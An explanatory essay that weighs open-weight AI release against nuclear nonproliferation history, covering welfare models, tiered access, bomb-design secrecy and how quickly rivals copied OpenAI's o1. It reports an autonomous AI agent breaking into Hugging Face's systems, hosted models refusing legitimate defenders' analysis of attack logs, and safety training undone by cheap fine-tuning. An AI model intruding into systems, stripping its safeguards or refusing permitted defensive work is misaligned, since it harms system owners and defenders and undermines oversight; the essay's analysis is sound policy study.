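An incident in the same month provided better evidence for part of his argument. Hugging Face, the main platform for publishing open models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into parts of its systems. Its staff first tried using hosted AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff then did the analysis with an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, on their own machines. OpenAI later identified one of its internal research models, which it had been testing with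 reduced safeguards, as the main cause of the break-in.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, warns against reading too much into this case. The safeguards on hosted models did delay a legitimate defender, but publishing more model weights would not necessarily have prevented the intrusion. Hugging Face itself recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models, with a vetted model on the defender's own machines as a backup.

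Commey also built a mathematical version of the argument, with three groups of people. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, can steal weights, distil a hosted model or find a foreign alternative. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders include everyone from software maintainers to hospitals. When a developer withholds a model, adversaries and defenders each look for a substitute. Adversaries find one at an average rate of λ_S per year and defenders at λ_D, so their average waits are 1/λ_S and 1/λ_D years. In Commey's baseline, λ_S is 0.95 and λ_D is 0.70, so adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43.

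The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). If the model is equally useful to everyone, this is also how much release adds to the group's expected capability at that date. After one year in the baseline, release adds 0.39 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.50 for defenders, on a scale where 1 is the model's full value. So defenders lose more than sophisticated adversaries do if the model is withheld. But release adds nearly 1 for opportunistic attackers, because they have almost no other way to get the capability. Whether release is a good idea then depends largely on how many of these attackers there are and how much harm they do.

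### When release becomes the better choice

Commey's simplest comparison looks at one kind of broad release and one kind of controlled access. Let Ψ be social welfare under release minus social welfare under control. Then

Ψ(λ_S) = Ψ(0) + (αq_S/ρ) × λ_S/(λ_S + ρ)

Here q_S is how much capability the model gives sophisticated adversaries, α is the harm they do with each unit of it, and ρ is the discount rate. Ψ(0) is the advantage of release if these adversaries could never find a substitute, and it will often be negative. The second term is the harm they would do with a substitute even if the developer withheld the model. It grows as they get faster at finding one, so release adds less harm.

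To find the point at which the two policies are equally good, divide the loss from release when adversaries have no substitute by the total harm they would do with permanent access:

θ = −Ψ(0) ÷ (αq_S/ρ)

If θ is between 0 and 1, the threshold is λ_S* = ρθ/(1 − θ), and release is better whenever adversaries find substitutes faster than that. With Commey's discount rate of 0.35 and a hypothetical θ of 0.6, the threshold is 0.525 per year, so release is better if adversaries would need less than about 1.9 years on average to find a substitute. With a θ of 0.9, that average would have to be below about four months.

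Outside that range there is no threshold. If θ is 1 or more, opportunistic misuse and permanent losses are so large that control is better even if every sophisticated adversary already has the capability. If θ is 0 or less, the benefits of access are so large that release is better even if adversaries have no other source. People may therefore disagree about open models even when they agree about how fast states and criminal gangs can get substitutes.

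Commey then compares four policies using a welfare formula in which a large gap between attackers and defenders does disproportionate harm. Only the differences between the resulting welfare figures matter.

| Policy | Who gets the model | Welfare in the baseline | Share of 2,048 combinations of assumptions in which it does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | Selected defenders at once, everyone later | −1.067 | 31.3% |
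| Safeguarded open weights | Everyone at once, with safeguards that skilled users can remove | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | Approved users only, through hosting or other restrictions | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Everyone at once, with few safeguards | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The results only modestly support open release. Publishing weights with safeguards often does well, because even removable safeguards deter casual attackers, but publishing them with almost no safeguards rarely does well. Controlled access does best in only 2.5% of cases when opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it is in the highest quarter. These shares are not probabilities. When Commey widened the ranges of the assumptions, controlled access did best in 32.3% of cases, almost as often as open weights with safeguards (33.4%).

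The defender-first window resembles Toner's adaptation buffer, and Commey's formula for it shows why the length of a delay can mislead. If selected defenders put protection in place at a rate of μ per year, the chance that they finish before adversaries find a substitute and before public release after τ years is

μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

At the baseline rates, with μ = 2.5, a one-year window succeeds about 70% of the time. With slow defenders (μ = 0.5) and fast adversaries (λ_S = 4), it succeeds 11% of the time, and an endless window would barely raise that.

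All of these numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured how long sophisticated attackers or ordinary defenders take to find a substitute, how quickly defenders turn access into working protection, or how much harm comes from people who could get the capability only through public release. We also do not know how much extra protection many independent defenders provide, or how often hosted models refuse legitimate security work.

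Commey also assumes that adversaries and defenders find their substitutes independently. This assumption fits poorly with files that are easy to copy, because a thief who posts stolen weights online supplies both groups on the same day. But not everyone who has the weights can use them. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3, so most small hospitals could not run it.

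The case for release is probably much better in cybersecurity than in biology, where defences take far longer to build.

### Driving use out of sight

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, adds that restrictions may push dangerous activity out of sight. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, is particularly concerned about poorer countries. Only 30 countries have public cloud centres with the chips AI needs, and the United States and China together have nearly as many of these centres as the rest of the world. Most countries can't train an advanced model, so open weights are one of their few ways to run one under their own control. Without open weights, these countries must send their data to foreign providers, turn to suppliers outside Western rules or use models informally with no supervision.

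His evidence for this displacement is suggestive but indirect. In one survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or knew that employees were using AI tools their organisation had banned. American prosecutors also broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of advanced chips. These cases show that people evade bans, but neither concerns restrictions on weights. A ban that some people evade may also still reduce total harm.

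Gomes also points out that keeping weights private doesn't make safeguards secure. Researchers undid the safety training of a hosted OpenAI model by fine-tuning it (training it further) on just ten examples, which cost less than $0.20. A provider can at least inspect the examples customers upload, but it can't do so when people download the weights and train the model themselves.

He wants open models to be regulated, and he accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks from extreme capabilities. He would put the controls in the chips. The hardware would keep signed records of large training runs and check in regularly with an oversight body, and the most capable models would run only on approved installations. The last rule fits poorly with the rest of his argument, because not just anybody could download and run those models. His plan also depends on the kind of chokepoint that Kapoor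 and Narayanan distrust.

### Opening models by degrees

Supporters of tiered release reply that developers have options between publishing a model's weights and withholding them from everyone. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose that models be open in proportion to how safe tests show them to be. Most could remain freely downloadable. For a model that exceeds a danger threshold but has clear scientific value, a developer could let approved researchers download the weights, much as UK Biobank gives approved researchers access to medical data. Others could work with the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that prevents them from obtaining the weights.

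Giving access to selected defenders answers part of the case for open release without giving access to everyone else. But Commey finds that a selected group can replace broad access only if it covers the systems at risk and works about as fast as the wider community would. Small organisations with the weakest security are also the least likely to apply for a researcher's licence.

Approved downloads also become more likely to leak as more institutions hold copies. If 200 institutions each hold a copy and each has a 1% chance per year of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 87%. Sandboxes are much safer against leaks because the weights stay with the developer, though researchers can do less in a sandbox.

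Tiered release also depends on other developers adopting it. Özcan and colleagues note that Anthropic flagged its model Claude Opus 4 as a possible aid to making weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher on general tests of ability a few weeks later. General tests don't measure danger in biology, so R1 may have been less risky than Opus 4. But without common standards, one company can release a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Özcan and colleagues also accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

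### What the disagreement turns on

Supporters of nonproliferation, resilience and open release disagree partly about values, such as how much freedom to give up for safety. But they also disagree about several matters that evidence can help to settle:

- Whether controlling materials is enough. Nuclear controls have concentrated on uranium and plutonium, and chips might play the same role for AI. According to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), they can't, because smugglers already move them and Chinese companies may learn to make their own.
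- How much existence information gives away. This is the knowledge that something can be done, without the knowledge of how. If it helps rivals a great deal, protecting the weights achieves less, and an adaptation buffer starts to shrink as soon as a company announces what its model can do.
- Whether law or technical locks slow copying. Tiered release needs at least one of them to work, and so does Gomes's plan for chips.
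- Whether anyone can undo a release. Commey charges open release a one-time cost for being irreversible. That cost would fall if developers could withdraw or repair models that people had already downloaded.
- Which bottlenecks remain once the weights are public. Shortages of chips, electricity or skill would hold back attackers, but they would hold back defenders as well.
- How much time restriction buys. Supporters of nonproliferation want years of protection against biological weapons, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan expect a few months at most. Even a long delay helps only if somebody uses it to build defences.

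## Bomb designs spread while bomb material stayed under control

Nuclear weapons are the usual model for restricting AI, but governments have been much better at controlling the material a bomb requires than at keeping bomb designs secret. They have mostly kept control of enriched uranium and plutonium. By the late 1960s, though, the US government had reason to doubt that keeping a basic design secret offered much protection.

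### Three physicists and a library

In 1963, when four countries had tested nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. American analysts called this the "Nth country problem", where N was the next country to get the bomb. In May 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, which designed American nuclear weapons, began an experiment to find out how hard it would be for such a country to design a bomb without access to secrets.

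The laboratory gave the job to two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who worked on it half-time. Robert Selden joined them full-time in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. None of them knew anything about weapon design; their theses were on radioactive decay, iron under high pressure and liquid helium. Dobson recalled once seeing a model of a chain reaction made of mousetraps and ping-pong balls.

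*Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) lists the operating rules. The physicists were to design an explosive powerful enough that a few of them would give a small country more influence in foreign affairs. They could read anything unclassified, including a large literature on explosives, shock waves and reactors published since 1945. They could also ask Livermore's staff for calculations and experiments, as long as they specified exactly what they wanted. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give away a hint through a facial expression. The physicists kept a list of possible leaks, including an unusual paperweight on a colleague's desk that they had avoided asking about.

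They chose the harder of the two types of bomb the United States used in 1945, partly because it was a more interesting problem. They had a final design by December 1966, after about three person-years of work, nearly half of it spent writing reports. The laboratory gave them the results of an imaginary test in April 1967, and the committee baked them a cake that read "Welcome to the Club".

Popular accounts are too confident that the bomb would have worked. Its designers thought it would work even without a real test, though they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one. Two Livermore physicists who reviewed the work thought confidence in the predicted yield was unwarranted, and their better computer programs disagreed with some of the designers' figures. Government censors have removed most of the rest of their review. In *Re-examining The Nth Country Experiment*, the historian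 Alex Wellerstein (2012) concluded that the released text contained no evidence of success, and he guessed that the yield would have been a few kilotons at most. The best evidence that the bomb would have worked was Dobson's memory of being told by James Frank, a veteran weapons designer at Livermore, that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

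Documents published by the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains declassified records, make it look more likely that the Nth Country Experiment succeeded. According to one of them, *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969), Frank told officials that the experiment had succeeded and that this fact was not secret. A State Department notice also described the design as workable. Livermore evidently considered the experiment a success, but outsiders still can't check its reasons.

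The experiment left out most of the work of making a bomb. Under its rules, the physicists assumed that somebody could make any material into any shape, and they didn't have to obtain plutonium. Another member of Livermore's staff estimated that plutonium plants would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred employees. He considered this the main expense of a small country's weapon. Frank also placed the physicists in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same.

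### A magazine and the hydrogen bomb

The United States nevertheless tries hard to keep weapon designs secret by law. Most government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. But under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, or the production of their material, is secret from the moment it exists until the government declassifies it. The Act calls this information Restricted Data, and lawyers call it "born classified" or "born secret". *'Born Classified'* (Goodale, 1979) explained that the government doesn't have to show that anyone leaked or stole the information, or that an official ever classified it. The Livermore physicists' own notes fell under this rule, so the physicists needed security clearances even though their project barred them from looking at secret information.

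In 1979 the government used the law against *The Progressive*, a magazine for which the journalist Howard Morland had written an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had relied on interviews and public sources, and the magazine argued that any diligent person could find the same information. The government replied that some of it had never appeared in print, and that even published facts could be dangerous when put together.

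The judge blocked publication that March. In his ruling (Warren, 1979, *United States v. Progressive, Inc*), he doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb requires a large, sophisticated industry and many skilled people. But he thought it could save a medium-sized country from wasting time on approaches that don't work. He answered the objection that other countries would get the bomb eventually by saying that a delay can matter a great deal, and cited Hitler's failure to deploy his V-1 and V-2 weapons soon enough to change the war.

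Warren also compared the harm each possible mistake could do. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom, and he knew of no earlier American injunction of this kind. Wrongly allowing it might help cause a nuclear war. Only the first mistake could be corrected later. People who want to delay the release of powerful open-weight models make a similar argument.

The injunction did not keep the secret. Parker's 2009 article, also called *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, describes how physicists at another government laboratory wrote to a senator to point out published sources that revealed it. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it anyway. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then explained the secret in a letter to another senator, and a newspaper printed that too. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* ran Morland's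 article in November 1979, about eight months after Warren's ruling. According to MacKenzie's essay collection *Knowing Machines*, the lawsuit had drawn attention to the article and in effect confirmed some of Morland's guesses.

Hydrogen bombs spread little after Morland's article was published. Warren counted five countries that had them in 1979, and since then only India and North Korea have claimed to test one. A hydrogen bomb needs an ordinary nuclear bomb to set it off, so a country that has the design still needs fissile material.

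The law is still in force, and Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that it could apply to AI. A model that assembled bomb instructions from public sources might be communicating Restricted Data. If users could extract such instructions from an open-weight model, the weights themselves might be born secret, while for a hosted model perhaps only the outputs would be. They also question whether restricting information is the right tool. The *Progressive* case gives their doubt some support, because the court could delay publication by one magazine but had no practical way to stop everyone else who could work out the same information from sharing it.

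### The Khan network

Smugglers soon offered foreign governments much more detailed designs than anything in Morland's article. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, had worked in the Dutch uranium enrichment industry in the 1970s and taken home documents describing centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. He used the documents to build up Pakistan's own programme. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), Pakistan then moved to a better type of centrifuge, which left Khan with surplus older parts. In the mid-1980s he began exporting equipment through many of the channels he had used to import it.

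Libya was one of Khan's customers, and its experience shows the difference between getting a design and getting a bomb. According to a 2008 IAEA report, Khan first offered Libya centrifuge technology in 1984, but a Libyan official thought it too demanding for the country. Libya later changed its mind and received its first 20 assembled centrifuges in 1997. It did not successfully test one of that type until 2000. It then ordered 10,000 of a more advanced type. From late 2002, a network with suppliers and intermediaries in more than a dozen countries delivered large quantities of parts, but the rotating parts never came. In October 2003 Western intelligence agencies intercepted a shipment of components, and two months later Libya renounced its weapons programme.

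By then Libya had also held a bomb design for nearly two years. *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright, 2008) describes it as a nearly complete set of blueprints and manuals for a Chinese warhead tested in 1966. Libya had apparently done nothing with it. The IAEA found no sign of work on a weapon and concluded that Libya couldn't have made the components.

The paper blueprints went to Washington under IAEA seal, but electronic designs were harder to recover. In 2004, Swiss investigators seized more than 1,000 megabytes of encrypted files from the Tinners, a Swiss family who had worked with Khan. A gigabit connection could carry that much data in about eight seconds. The files included designs for weapons smaller and more advanced than the one in Libya. Crail reports in *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* that the Swiss government destroyed the files under IAEA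 supervision to keep them from terrorists. But investigators had reportedly also found copies of the advanced design on computers in Bangkok and several other cities. Pakistan denied that any foreigner had access to its designs. Albright told KPBS (2008) that people could have copied the electronic design many times, and nobody has shown that the Swiss destroyed the last copy.

Khan's business also shows that governments controlled bomb material imperfectly. He sold the means of producing it, and Albright and Hinderstein judge that Iran would probably not have developed centrifuge enrichment without his network. According to news reports, China gave Pakistan enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, as well as a bomb design. Still, moving the equipment took years and involved ships, workshops and payments that intelligence agencies could trace. Libya tried for two decades to enrich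 uranium and never succeeded.

### What a blueprint leaves out

Libya's failure to use its blueprints fits an argument by MacKenzie and his fellow sociologist Graham Spinardi, who distinguish explicit knowledge from tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of explicit knowledge as information that people can put into words or symbols, and so can store and copy in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge usually has to pass from person to person, or each new group has to work it out again by trial and error. If explicit knowledge were enough to make a bomb, a country with the material and a good blueprint could follow the instructions.

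The first bomb took far more people than its inventors had expected. In 1942 the physicist Eugene Wigner thought putting a bomb together would be easy once there was enough plutonium. Early plans for Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, called for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Much of the extra work was practical, such as shaping metals that nobody had handled before, casting explosives without cracks, and getting many parts to work together.

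Later countries had an easier start, yet none matched the American time.

| Country | Help from an earlier programme | Start | First test | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | A spy's detailed description of the American bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos | 1947 | 1952 | 5 |
| France | No known help with design | 1955 | 1960 | 5 |
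| China | Soviet training and plant designs, but little about the weapon | About 1955 | 1964 | About 9 |

The Soviet and British cases are the most informative because both countries tried to copy the American bomb. The head of the Soviet project said that his scientists still had to do all the same calculations and experiments, despite the spy's material. The British had more than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos, but none had seen every part of the process. They built a bomb with a somewhat different design and solved some problems only at the last moment.

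Pakistan reportedly received a bomb design from China but took several years to master its main technique. An American official said that having a recipe "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". Iraq bought precision equipment and computer programs from Western companies but still had no finished design in 1991, after about 15 years. International inspectors who examined its programme after the Gulf War found that it was short of skilled people.

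This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of tacit knowledge, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge. All of these countries also had to produce fissile material, so the dates don't show how long the bomb alone would have taken. Their budgets and urgency also varied. Livermore provides a better comparison, because it could draw on American stocks of material and on Los Alamos's documents. Its first two bomb tests, in 1953, failed, and one left the test tower standing. But Livermore had deliberately tried a new type of design, so these failures are weak evidence of how hard it is to copy an old one. The first tests by other countries all seem to have succeeded, which is evidence against the strongest version of the argument.

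In the Nth Country Experiment, three beginners with a library produced a bomb design that a veteran thought would work. The rules took manufacturing for granted, which is where the Soviet, British and Chinese programmes had most of their trouble. The result is therefore mostly compatible with the difficulties those programmes had. Frank told officials that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that passing on understanding was much harder.

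The evidence conflicts on how much experience it takes to design a bomb. American weapons designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a newcomer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One had tried to write a textbook of everything he knew but couldn't. But these designers worked on compact, sophisticated weapons, in which small errors matter more than in a simple bomb. Some were also arguing against a ban on nuclear tests at the time, so they had a reason to stress what calculation can't replace. Tacit knowledge probably matters much less for designing a crude bomb than for making one work, though the reviewers' doubts about the predicted yield suggest that the three physicists had missed something that experience would have taught them.

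This evidence fits the conclusion of Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that a country without tacit knowledge will have more early failures, higher costs and longer delays, but will probably succeed if it has enough money and determination. MacKenzie and Spinardi also warn that the need for tacit knowledge may be becoming less of a barrier, since a country can now buy computers, software and machine tools that earlier programmes had to build for themselves. They could not rule out that someone who obtained the material illegally could make a crude bomb by a less demanding route.

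### A blueprint and a weight file

AI model weights are easy to copy, like the Tinners' files, but a leak of weights is more serious in one way, because the weights are the finished product, while a blueprint describes a device that somebody still has to build. Anyone who downloads the weights and has suitable chips can use freely available software to run essentially the same model as the developer. Training the model may have taken hundreds of specialists who knew how to choose data and rescue a failing training run, but the recipient needs none of their skill.

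Copies of a file are also exact, so someone copying a model doesn't have to ask its developer whether a defect in the copy matters. Two bombs built from the same drawings are never quite identical, because batches of material vary and parts get scratched. In the late 1980s, production plants sent Livermore's designers 150 to 200 questions a month about each type of weapon, asking whether some small defect mattered.

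The weights can also carry practical skill. Dennis describes how skill moved into equipment with PCR, a method for copying DNA. When biologists first used it, each laboratory depended on a technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Now laboratories buy a machine. AI models do something similar for many kinds of computer work. A model trained on large amounts of code and practice problems can find and fix bugs in ways that programmers would struggle to write down as rules. MacKenzie and Spinardi contrasted computer programs, which are easy to copy, with tacit skill, which each group has to develop again. An AI model stores some of that skill in a file that people can copy.

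Someone who steals a model's weights can use and adapt the model, but does not learn how to train a better one. The model is also of limited help with tasks that involve physical work. Even if it could answer every question about bomb design, its user would be roughly where Dobson and Selden were in 1967, with a design but no plutonium.

How reassuring the nuclear record is therefore depends on the type of misuse. It is fairly reassuring about nuclear weapons and somewhat less so about pathogens, whose materials are easier to obtain. It gives little reassurance about cyberattacks, because someone with a model that can break into computers doesn't need a factory to carry out an attack.

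### Why so few countries have the bomb

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than Kennedy feared. The National Security Archive considers access to fissile material the most significant barrier, and the cases above mostly support that, since Livermore's physicists, Libya and Iraq all got further with designs than with material. Secrecy about designs can't be the main reason so few countries have the bomb, because capable physicists have been able to work out basic designs for decades.

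But many countries could have made the material and chose not to build bombs. Japan keeps several tonnes of separated plutonium on its own territory under IAEA inspection, and each tonne is 125 significant quantities. Japan, Germany and South Korea have the industry for a weapons programme. They are also allied with the United States, which has promised to defend them. In the 1970s and 1980s, the United States persuaded South Korea and Taiwan to abandon weapons work. South Africa built a small arsenal and then dismantled it when its political situation changed.

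Nearly all the countries without nuclear weapons have also promised not to acquire them, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. The treaty and the control of material strengthen each other. Inspectors who account for a country's uranium and plutonium reassure its neighbours, who then have less reason to want a bomb. Many governments never had much interest in one because of the cost and the risk of provoking an enemy.

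MacKenzie and Spinardi thought governments had concentrated on material, perhaps because it is so concrete, and had given too little attention to tacit knowledge and to what makes countries want the bomb. They quote the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, who held that nuclear weapons will stop spreading only if countries believe they are safer without them. He was probably right about wealthy countries with powerful allies. Control of material seems to have mattered most for governments that wanted a bomb and were hard to dissuade, and even then it sometimes only delayed them, as with Pakistan and North Korea.

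Control of bomb material is almost all that has kept terrorists from building a bomb. They sign no treaties and have no alliances to lose, so neither diplomacy nor a security guarantee gives them a reason to hold back, and the same is true of a criminal who downloads an AI model.

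## How much is given away by knowing that something can be done

The three young physicists who designed a bomb at Livermore in the 1960s knew that such a bomb could work, an advantage that the scientists who went to Los Alamos in 1943 did not have. This knowledge is the simplest form of existence information. In *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter of a book first published in 1950, the mathematician Norbert Wiener called it the one secret of the atomic bomb that the United States might have kept. He wrote that a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already about 50% of the way there. He expected that capable scientists anywhere in the world could then do the rest within a few years.

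Wiener did not measure the 50%, but he gave a reason for thinking the share was large. People who send coded messages sometimes mix in meaningless ones to waste the codebreakers' time. A codebreaker who makes no progress on a message can't tell whether the code is hard or there is nothing to find, so it helps a great deal to know that the message is real. Scientists working on an unsolved problem similarly may not know whether it has a solution.

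### Why a bare fact can be worth so much

The Americans lost a good deal of time to this kind of doubt, which a country starting after Hiroshima could have avoided. According to Dennis, news of nuclear fission reached American physicists around the start of 1939, but the armed services showed little interest in a weapon. Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research, set up three scientific committees in turn. He asked President Roosevelt to back a large effort only after the third reported that a bomb was feasible in a reasonable time. Roosevelt gave his first approval in October 1941, and nobody achieved a chain reaction until December 1942.

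Suppose a project costs C and is worth V if it succeeds. Let p be the chance that the thing is possible at all, and q the chance that this team succeeds if it is. The expected gain is

pqV − C

Suppose a government is considering a project that would cost $2 billion and be worth $10 billion if it succeeded. The government thinks there is a 20% chance that the project is possible, and a 50% chance that it would succeed if so. It therefore expects to lose $1 billion. Once somebody else has done it, the government knows the project is possible, and its expected gain is $3 billion. It now has a good reason to pay for the project, even though it has learned nothing about how to build it.

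Knowing that something can be done also affects when people give up. Suppose a team has ten possible approaches, at most one of which works, and starts out 50% confident that one of them does. If eight fail, its confidence should fall to about 17%, which leaves each remaining approach with about an 8% chance. Many teams would stop there. A team that knows one of the ten works would give each of the last two a 50% chance and carry on.

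A demonstration can also rule out some dead ends, but how many depends on what people can observe. In 1939 Albert Einstein warned Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft. Hiroshima showed that an aircraft could carry one, so designers elsewhere could rule out bombs that only a ship could carry.

### Facts, methods and attention

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information. His classification helps to separate knowing that something can be done from other kinds of information. Specific data, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence or the blueprint for a hydrogen bomb, create a "data hazard". A general idea creates an "idea hazard" if a well-prepared person can work out the details. An "attention hazard" arises when someone draws attention to facts that are already public,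 because an attacker has many options and may not know which to pursue.

Bostrom discusses demonstrations that something is possible alongside idea hazards, but a demonstration can come years after the idea. Physicists in several countries had the idea of a fission bomb in 1939, and they learned in August 1945 that it worked. In Bostrom's scheme, an AI model's weights are data, and a company's description of its training method is an idea. A public demonstration of the model shows that such a model can be built and also draws attention.

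Trying to hide something can also draw attention to it, because an adversary who notices the attempt may conclude that the secret is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

### The bomb as a test

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after Hiroshima, but this is weak evidence for Wiener's prediction because Soviet scientists knew much more than that a bomb was possible. The physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed them details of the American plutonium bomb, and they could also read the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project that the US Army released on August 12, 1945.

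One of the army's rules for the report allowed facts that competent scientists could deduce from what they already knew and the news that the project had succeeded. According to Dennis, the report covered the production and assembly of the uranium bomb at some length but had little on the plutonium bomb. The chemistry and machining of plutonium were among the project's real secrets. Since Fuchs supplied much of what the report left out, nobody can tell how fast the Soviet project would have gone with only the news of Hiroshima.

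The Soviet case is better evidence that silence can be informative. In early 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov searched Western journals for responses to his work on fission and found that the leading researchers had stopped publishing on the subject. American physicists had agreed to withhold such papers. Flyorov correctly inferred from the missing papers that a secret bomb project was under way. He wrote to Stalin in April, and the government authorised a small programme that September. His letter probably wasn't decisive, because Soviet spies had already reported on British plans for a bomb.

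Secrecy also slowed the side keeping the secrets. Wiener recalled that three separate American military projects ran into the same type of equation during the war, which he had helped to solve. The rules prevented the projects from sharing the answer, so each had to find it again, losing at least six months to a year. He thought an enemy would have had to make very good use of the answer to do as much damage as the delay did.

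The case of ten captured German nuclear scientists is closer to a clean test. The British were holding them in a country house called Farm Hall, and secretly recording their conversations, when the radio reported the bombing of Hiroshima. Werner Heisenberg, the most prominent of them, at first doubted the news and estimated that a bomb would need about a tonne of uranium-235. Eight days later he gave the others a lecture with a far smaller, more realistic figure. He had worked on uranium for years and had by then read some details in the newspapers, but the main thing he had learned was that his earlier reasoning had to be wrong somewhere.

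Correcting a calculation is much easier than building a bomb. Every later country knew that a bomb was possible, yet none built one as quickly as the Americans, who took three years. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that knowing something can be done is half the work. The American project was exceptionally large, so a comparison with projects of similar size might show that this knowledge saved some time. But later countries still had to produce fissile material and build up their own tacit knowledge. Knowing that a bomb was possible seems to have influenced governments' decisions to start a project more than it helped them complete one.

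### The race to copy o1

Advances in AI face fewer physical obstacles to copying, so knowing that something can be done could matter more there. On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a hosted "reasoning model" that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a difficult American high-school mathematics competition, compared with 12% for its standard model, GPT-4o.

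Other companies quickly caught up with OpenAI's o1. The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model on November 20, 2024, 69 days after OpenAI released a preview of o1. Alibaba followed that month and Google in December. On January 20, 2025, about four months after the o1 preview, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which roughly matched o1 on several tests, along with a paper explaining how it had trained the model. Moonshot AI announced a comparable model the same day.

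DeepSeek could have learned from OpenAI's announcement of o1, published research and o1's outputs. The announcement revealed more than the fact that OpenAI had succeeded. OpenAI wrote that it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. It also showed that results improved steadily with more of this training and with more time to think. Competitors could learn from this where to use their computing power, but not what to reward or how to keep the training stable.

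Published research supplied much of the method. Google researchers had shown in 2022 that models do better on hard problems when they write out their steps. DeepSeek had described its own reinforcement learning algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1. The algorithm has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares each attempt with the rest of the group. If an attempt earns reward r, its score is

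(r − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two of eight attempts are right and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes attempts like the right ones more likely and attempts like the wrong ones less likely.

DeepSeek first applied this to an existing model without giving it any worked examples of reasoning. Automatic checks of the final answer and its format determined the reward. According to DeepSeek's paper, the resulting model, R1-Zero, raised its score on the same mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%.

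How much DeepSeek gained from o1's outputs is disputed. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek later said it had not copied reasoning from OpenAI's models, though its base model had learned from web pages that might contain text those models had generated. OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage, so there was less to copy. R1-Zero's training also suggests that DeepSeek did not need to copy o1's reasoning, but R1-Zero's base model may have benefited from OpenAI's outputs in other ways.

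The announcement therefore helped, but probably only modestly. Sixty-nine days is a short time to start from nothing, so DeepSeek was probably already working on something similar. DeepSeek's paper describes two approaches that failed: grading each step of the reasoning, and searching through a tree of partial solutions. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 used one or both. Knowing that o1 existed had not ruled out either approach, but it gave DeepSeek a good reason to keep going after both failed.

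### When nobody needs to be told

In October 2026 two companies solved the same famous problem, and neither needed the other's announcement to do it. The problem concerned 3-SAT, in which a computer must decide whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that a long list of simple conditions is satisfied. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, from 1999, held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) time, for some constant c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that many other results about hard problems depended on this hypothesis.

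On October 26, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that the hypothesis was false. Its algorithm takes time 2 to the power of roughly n × log log n ÷ √(log n), ignoring constants and smaller factors, and that exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. Anthropic posted its own refutation the next day. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) dates Anthropic's core discovery to October 16, ten days before OpenAI's release, which suggests that Anthropic did not copy OpenAI's result. An internal model made the discovery with no human input while producing 14 million tokens, or roughly ten million words.

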